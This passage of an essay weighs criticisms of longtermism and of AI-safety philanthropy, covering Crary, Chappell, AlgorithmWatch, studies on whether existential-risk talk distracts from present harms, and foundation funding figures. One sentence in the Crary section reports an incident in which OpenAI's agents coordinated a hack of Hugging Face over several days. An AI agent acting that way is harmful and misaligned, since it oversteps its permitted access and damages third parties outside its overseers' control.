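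*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy used a fellowship to place an adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access to an important office, but the paper does not identify a policy that changed because of it.

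### Crary on donors and injustice

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to this kind of influence even when it is legal and well meant. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) argues that tax exemptions let large foundations decide what counts as a public good, using money that voters could otherwise have directed, while answering to almost nobody for the results. She thinks longtermism appeals to rich donors because it leaves the source of their wealth unexamined and encourages them to see themselves as saviours of the world. She calls the suspicions of fraud at FTX a "sideshow" because the same problem remains when donors obey the law.

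Her second objection is to the way longtermists compare outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain, from a standpoint outside any particular society. Crary says this hides injustice, because nobody can understand a wrong such as racism without knowing the history of the institutions that sustain it. She says it also makes harms short of extinction seem minor. Her main example is climate change, which is already killing and displacing people, and which MacAskill and Ord rank below AI and engineered diseases.

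In her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary applied the argument to technology companies. She said longtermism lets them present the race to build human-level AI as philanthropy while they play down biased algorithms, exploited workers and energy use. She contrasted "AI safety", which she defined as concern about a rogue AI, with "AI ethics", which covers the harms AI does now.

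In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) replies to essays that Crary wrote with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. He sees no inconsistency in trying to make society more equal while encouraging billionaires, as long as they exist, to give their money away well. He also asks why nobody could estimate the harm of racism, even roughly, when effective altruists are willing to estimate the harm of extinction. He thinks effective altruists should fund the fight against structural injustice if critics have good evidence that it does more good than other causes, but that critics have no grounds for calling it the better choice without that evidence.

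Chappell defends a moderate form of longtermism. Like MacAskill, he thinks it is good for more happy people to exist, but he allows that we may care more about people who already exist. He leaves open how longtermists should act on this, whether by working on particular risks, doing more research, or helping society become wiser and richer.

Chappell's arguments are strong against anyone who thinks it wrong in principle to compare causes. But he sets aside whether reliance on a few billionaires distorts the movement, so he does not answer Crary's main complaint about power. The recent growth in funding makes that complaint more serious. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it, and that it approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. The public has no part in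 this process, though it may be an excellent way to find good projects quickly.

Crary's account of what longtermists want is less convincing. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence, which is hard to describe as cover for a race to build it. Crary also doubts that language models will become agents that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, but AI systems can do serious harm without that ability. Coefficient Giving mentions funding an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the software company Hugging Face over several days.

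### AlgorithmWatch on inevitability and resources

Loi and colleagues wrote their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. They object first to technological determinism. They think many people start by supposing that superintelligence might arrive and end up treating its arrival as a fact to plan around. Citizens then debate how to align superintelligence with human values instead of deciding whether to allow it and who should control it.

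Loi and colleagues also reject the use of expected value, because multiplying a guessed probability by a nearly infinite number of future lives lets a speculative danger outweigh any violation of human rights today. They suspect that this method is biased towards dangers with short, simple causes. Eroding human rights could weaken democracy until countries cannot cooperate against a global threat, and they find this path to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. They concede that showing such a bias would take more research.

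Finally, they argue that longtermism receives "outsized resources" partly because it suits technology companies. A company can fund research into extinction without threatening its profits, whereas rules on discrimination or emotional manipulation would cost it money now.

The criticism of expected value works best against strong longtermism. It is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley, who count only the living, and Christiano, who is worried about the next three years. The charge of determinism fits some company executives well, but not campaigners for a moratorium, who think governments can stop superintelligence. The claim about resources is harder to dismiss. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised $10–30 million from Coefficient Giving for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. That is at most about 3%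 of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

A large gap in funding does not show that one cause took money or attention from the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. A critic who claims that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI has to show that the talk caused the investment, and that the investment made people neglect present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the resulting boom made people more worried about extinction.

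*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence, from three online experiments with 10,800 participants. People read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the catastrophic ones.

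Campaigners have found something similar. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, existential risk doesn't hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out much else.

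*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says of Hoes and Gilardi's result that reading a few headlines is very different from running a government department or a foundation, where staff and budgets are limited. It treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

Public interest in existential risk rose sharply in 2023, but the limited evidence from that year does not suggest that institutions abandoned AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The Ford Foundation gave her organisation $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work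 on AI's current harms. These funders might have given even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Competition for money is easier to see within a single foundation, although the competition there is between AI safety and global health. Chappell notes that in 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $350 million through GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives in poor countries. GiveWell reports a commitment of $175 million for 2026, an increase on the foundation's previous support but half the 2022 figure. AI safety is set to receive over $1 billion in the same year. Coefficient Giving says its total spending on global health is growing significantly, so the two GiveWell figures alone cannot show that AI displaced help for the poor.
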